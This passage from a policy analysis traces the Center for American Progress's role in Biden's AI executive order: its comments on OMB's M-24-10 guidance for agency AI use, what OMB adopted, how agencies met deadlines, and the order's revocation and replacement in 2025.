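The Department of Health and Human Services was apparently the only agency to answer in detail. The Department of Energy's *M-21-06* (2021) said only that the department had "no information in response". CAP and GFI cited a 2022 Stanford analysis in which 88 percent of agencies had published no inventory. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, a later Stanford study, also reports that 12 percent had published plans under Trump's order. This suggests that a few other agencies published something, so CAP and GFI slightly overstated the case when they wrote elsewhere that only the health department had complied.

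The deadline fell almost four months into Biden's presidency, so his administration was partly responsible for the failure. CAP had already brought up the inventory in its comments on the draft OMB guidance. In the report, CAP and GFI suggested that Biden direct agencies to finish the inventory, identify where private AI could undermine their programs, and explain how they would use their powers in response.

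### Caveats and the Supreme Court

CAP and GFI described their recommendations as a "menu" for discussion. They expected some would not be worth pursuing, and wanted more research before the government adopted any. They discussed the case law on contractors at length but had not analyzed the litigation risk of each proposal. This is a serious limitation, because many of the proposals depend on persuading a court that an old law covers a new technology.

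They also expected the Supreme Court to weaken or abolish *Chevron* deference, the rule that courts should accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Court abolished it on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what such a law means, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains.

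*Loper Bright* made CAP's proposals riskier wherever they relied on a new reading of an unclear statute. In *It's Time for Courts to Tackle AI Harms with Product Liability*, Fergusson and Villegas Bravo (2024) quote John Davisson of EPIC, who called that term's rulings "a calculated blow" to agencies' power to protect the public from technologies such as AI. But the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024) notes that *Chevron* had never applied to choices that Congress expressly left to an agency. The decision therefore probably mattered little to the grant proposal, which rests largely on OMB's express power to set financial management policy, or to the AI assessment, which would be a presidential instruction on how agencies prepare their rules. The contractor rule was already at risk from the major questions doctrine, which the Court left in place.

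## What part did CAP play in carrying out the order, and what became of it?

CAP helped carry out the order mainly by pressing OMB to change its guidance on how federal agencies use AI. OMB made some of the changes, mostly about telling the public when agencies use AI and when they exempt a system from the safeguards. Trump revoked the order less than ten months after the final guidance appeared, and OMB replaced the guidance in April 2025.

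The guidance was one of many tasks with a deadline. Public Citizen's *EO on AI* lists the order's tasks and the agencies responsible for them. Most of the deadlines it lists fall between 30 days and a year after the signing. The National Science Foundation had the longest, with 540 days to set up four new AI research institutes. OMB published a draft of the guidance on November 1, 2023, took comments until December 5, and issued the final version, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024, the day it was due.

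### What the guidance required

Shalanda Young, OMB's director, issued the guidance as a memorandum to the heads of agencies. Young (2024), in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, defined two categories of AI that need extra safeguards:

- *Safety-impacting AI* produces an action, or serves as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Software that runs the safety controls of a dam is an example.
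- *Rights-impacting AI* serves as a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or organization. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, their equal opportunities or their access to critical government services. Software that decides who qualifies for a benefit is an example.

Agencies had to follow nine minimum practices for AI in either category. Before using a system, they had to assess its purpose, risks and data, test it in realistic conditions, and get an evaluation from someone who had not helped develop it. While using it, they had to monitor it, review its risks at least once a year, reduce any new risks, train its operators, decide where a human must step in, and give public notice.

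Agencies had to follow six more practices for rights-impacting AI. They had to check a system for discrimination before using it, keep checking afterwards, and consult the communities it affected. They also had to notify people of adverse decisions, offer human review, and, where practicable, let people opt out in favor of a human.

An agency that had not done all this by December 1, 2024 had to stop using the system, but Young allowed three exceptions. OMB could grant an extension of up to a year. The agency's Chief AI Officer could waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer could also determine that a system on OMB's list of presumed uses did not meet either definition, which exempted it from all the minimum practices. Biden had already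 exempted national security systems, and OMB did not require intelligence agencies to follow the practices.

### What CAP asked for and what it got

The Center for American Progress (2023) sent OMB its comments on the last day of the comment period. Conner wrote them and thanked Nelson, among other colleagues, for contributing. In his summary, *CAP Highlights Strengths and Needed Clarifications in Comments to OMB AI Guidance*, Conner counted 13 concerns in the comments, but CAP was enthusiastic about the draft guidance as a whole. It particularly praised the two definitions and the lists of presumed uses, which it called the first specific American roadmap to the situations where AI could do the most harm.

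OMB received 208 submissions and explained its decisions in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), which does not name any commenter. If a change matches one of CAP's requests, others may therefore have influenced it as much as CAP did.

CAP's most important objection was to the power of the Chief AI Officer, who it feared could exempt "vast swathes of AI". The draft *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2023) let that officer decide on exemptions and waivers and report them to OMB within 30 days. CAP wanted agencies to publish these decisions and wanted a process for taking disputed ones to the deputy secretary, a department's second-ranking official.

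The final guidance included the publication requirement CAP wanted but not the second opinion, leaving the final say with the Chief AI Officer. Each agency had to release a summary of every exemption and waiver with its justification, as far as law and government policy allowed, and certify each year that they were still valid. This changed more for exemptions than for waivers, because the draft would already have required agencies to report waivers in their annual inventories of AI uses, which have a public version.

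**Notice to users.** The draft treated an entry in an agency's inventory as public notice, and only suggested linking to it where people would encounter the AI. CAP replied that hardly anyone would know to look there, and anyone who did would have to search a long PDF or spreadsheet. It asked for real-time notice with a link to the entry for that system. The final guidance came close to CAP's request. Under it, agencies "must" give reasonable and timely notice, and direct access to the public documentation, where people interact with a service that relies on AI and are likely to be affected by it.

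CAP had also wanted agencies to explain how and why a system reached its result, as the Blueprint recommends. OMB told agencies only to follow any explanation requirements they already had, arguing that government decisions vary too much for a single notice requirement.

CAP asked OMB to make agencies collect only the data they strictly needed and limit how long they kept it. It acknowledged that the Privacy Act of 1974 already applied to agencies, but saw no reason OMB could not go further. OMB added no such practice, and its response mentions data minimization only when discussing whether agencies should collect demographic data to test for bias. This was a defeat for CAP, since privacy is one of the Blueprint's five principles.

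**Failed assessments.** An impact assessment has three parts, covering a system's purpose, risks and data. In the draft, only the part on risks warned that agencies should not use a system that did badly. CAP wanted failure in any part, or in the independent evaluation, to rule a system out. OMB added neither rule, but it did tighten the testing requirement by removing "to the extent practicable" from the provision that tests show a system would deliver its benefits.

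Oddly, agencies had to stop using a system if they skipped the assessment, but were not explicitly barred from using one if the assessment found poor data. OMB did require them to stop when they could not reduce a system's risks to an acceptable level, or could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination in their decisions.

**Disability and unions.** CAP wanted disability written into both definitions and added to the list of presumed uses as its own category. OMB did neither, but it added decisions about reasonable accommodation at work and about protective actions for disabled people to the list. CAP also asked OMB to list AI that affects union membership, organizing and collective bargaining. OMB instead reminded agencies of their bargaining obligations and told them to consult federal employees affected by a rights-impacting system. Those provisions cover how agencies introduce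 AI, whereas CAP was worried about how AI might affect organizing. The list already included workplace surveillance, which would cover some of the same systems.

CAP pointed out that Microsoft and Google were about to add generative AI to office software that almost every agency had already bought, while OMB's draft discussed it as something agencies would buy in future. CAP repeated its July request that federal guidance come first. OMB did not set that condition, but advised agencies to assess useful applications and put adequate safeguards in place.

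CAP was confused about how far the guidance reached. It argued that OMB should ignore complaints about the burden of the safeguards, because the safeguards bound only the government, its contractors and its grantees. Later in the same comments, it asked OMB to make clear that contractors and grants were covered. OMB replied that grants were outside the guidance, though it encouraged agencies to consider the minimum practices when setting criteria for awards. CAP also dismissed the burden too quickly, since agencies would need staff and money for the testing and review.

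OMB narrowed definitions that CAP had praised, after some commenters thought they were so broad that they would cover harmless uses. In the draft, AI was rights-impacting if its output was "a basis" for a decision, and in the final version it had to be "a principal basis". If a caseworker read a risk score along with a thick file of other evidence, the draft definition would have covered the score, but under the final one an agency could argue that the score was only a minor factor. OMB also dropped effects on communities from the definition of rights-impacting AI. The lists of presumed uses grew from 22 entries to 28, so the final guidance was more specific about risky uses but gave agencies more room to argue about the rest.

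### CAP and its allies

CAP wrote a second set of comments for a coalition. The Center for American Progress (2023) and 20 other organizations, including three large unions and the American Association of People with Disabilities, repeated most of CAP's main points more briefly and added demands about resources and labor. They wanted Chief AI Officers to have enough power and money to do the job. They also wanted agencies not to buy surveillance or management software that harms workers, and to reach an agreement with workers' representatives before buying AI. This last demand went well beyond OMB's instruction to consult employees.

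In January 2024 CAP joined eight other groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice, in a combined list of requests. Center for Democracy & Technology's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum on Advancing Governance, Innovation* (2024) gives page references to each group's own comments. Eight of the nine had asked for tighter rules on waivers, and OMB acted on that request. CAP is the only group cited for two other requests, neither of which OMB adopted: guidance on generative AI in office software and a revival of the inventory of agencies' regulatory powers.

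This suggests that CAP did best where many others agreed with it, though agreement was not always enough. OMB left out the privacy requirements that CAP, Data & Society and EPIC had all asked for.

CAP did not mention any of these disappointments when the final guidance appeared. In CAP's *CAP’s Alondra Nelson Praises OMB Guidance for Agencies on Use of AI*, Nelson said that the administration had turned the Blueprint "into a foundation" and claimed that the United States now had some of the world's most thoughtful and comprehensive rules for responsible AI use.

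The first remark is fair, since the guidance made safeguards drawn from the Blueprint compulsory for much of the government, which CAP had campaigned for. "Comprehensive" is harder to defend, because the rules did not cover private companies' own use of AI and lacked the privacy practices CAP had requested less than four months earlier. Nelson had contributed to CAP's comments, so she was well placed to say which requests OMB had turned down.

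### Did agencies meet their deadlines?

CAP's comments and Nelson's statement dealt with the content of the guidance. Other organizations, not CAP, checked whether agencies had carried out the order's tasks on time.

The White House reported that agencies had finished every action due in the first year on time. Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI had tried to verify earlier claims of this kind from public evidence. They divided the order into 150 requirements and looked for announcements, documents or news reports that went beyond the White House's own summary. When they published *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* in February 2024, the White House had claimed completion of 21 requirements due within 90 days. The researchers confirmed 11 as fully implemented, found eight in progress, and found no conclusive evidence for the other two.

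At the order's 180-day mark, Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* could confirm 49 of the 69 requirements that were due and that the White House called complete. Agencies may have completed the other 20 as well. Some of the work was sensitive, such as the assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure, and publishing it could have helped an attacker. But secrecy does not explain every gap. For example, the researchers could find nothing beyond the White House summary to show that the Transportation Department had set up a new working group on AI.

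The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, could examine internal documents and interview officials. Its report *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 requirements it checked, including the OMB guidance and the White House AI Council. This is better evidence than a White House summary, but it covers only a narrow set of tasks. GAO chose management and hiring requirements that were due by the end of March 2024 and had clear deliverables, so it did not test the harder work on civil rights or dangerous models.

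One of the 13 counted as "fully implemented" was finished late. The framework for giving new technologies priority in the approval process for cloud products was due in January 2024, but the General Services Administration issued the final version on June 27. Industrial Cyber's *White House issues policy on AI risk mitigation and benefits* reported that agencies had completed all the 90-day actions by late March, which is hard to reconcile with the June date unless the White House was counting a draft.

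### The revocation and what survived

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, three months before the deadline for the new research institutes. The deadline for the minimum practices had passed only seven weeks before the revocation, so agencies had little time under the full set of safeguards while the order was in force.

The guidance outlasted the order for a while because OMB had also issued it under two statutes, which the revocation did not repeal. Later in January, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for OMB to revise M-24-10. OMB replaced it in April with M-25-21, as GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025) recounts. In the new memorandum, OMB put more emphasis on speeding up the use of AI and also told agencies to maintain "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy".

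Much of the administrative structure survived. The GAO found that in July 2025 agencies still had to have a Chief AI Officer and prepare an annual inventory of their AI uses. They also had to set policies on generative AI. In 2023, CAP had wanted government-wide guidance on generative AI to be a condition of using the new office software widely.

CAP could claim little credit for the parts that lasted. Biden's order had created the post of Chief AI Officer without any request from Conner, and the inventories dated from Trump's first term. CAP's clearest gains, the published summaries of exemptions and the direct notice to users, were terms of M-24-10. Once OMB rescinded that memorandum, they would survive only if OMB repeated them in the new one. The inventories were more secure because Congress had required them in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which a president cannot revoke.
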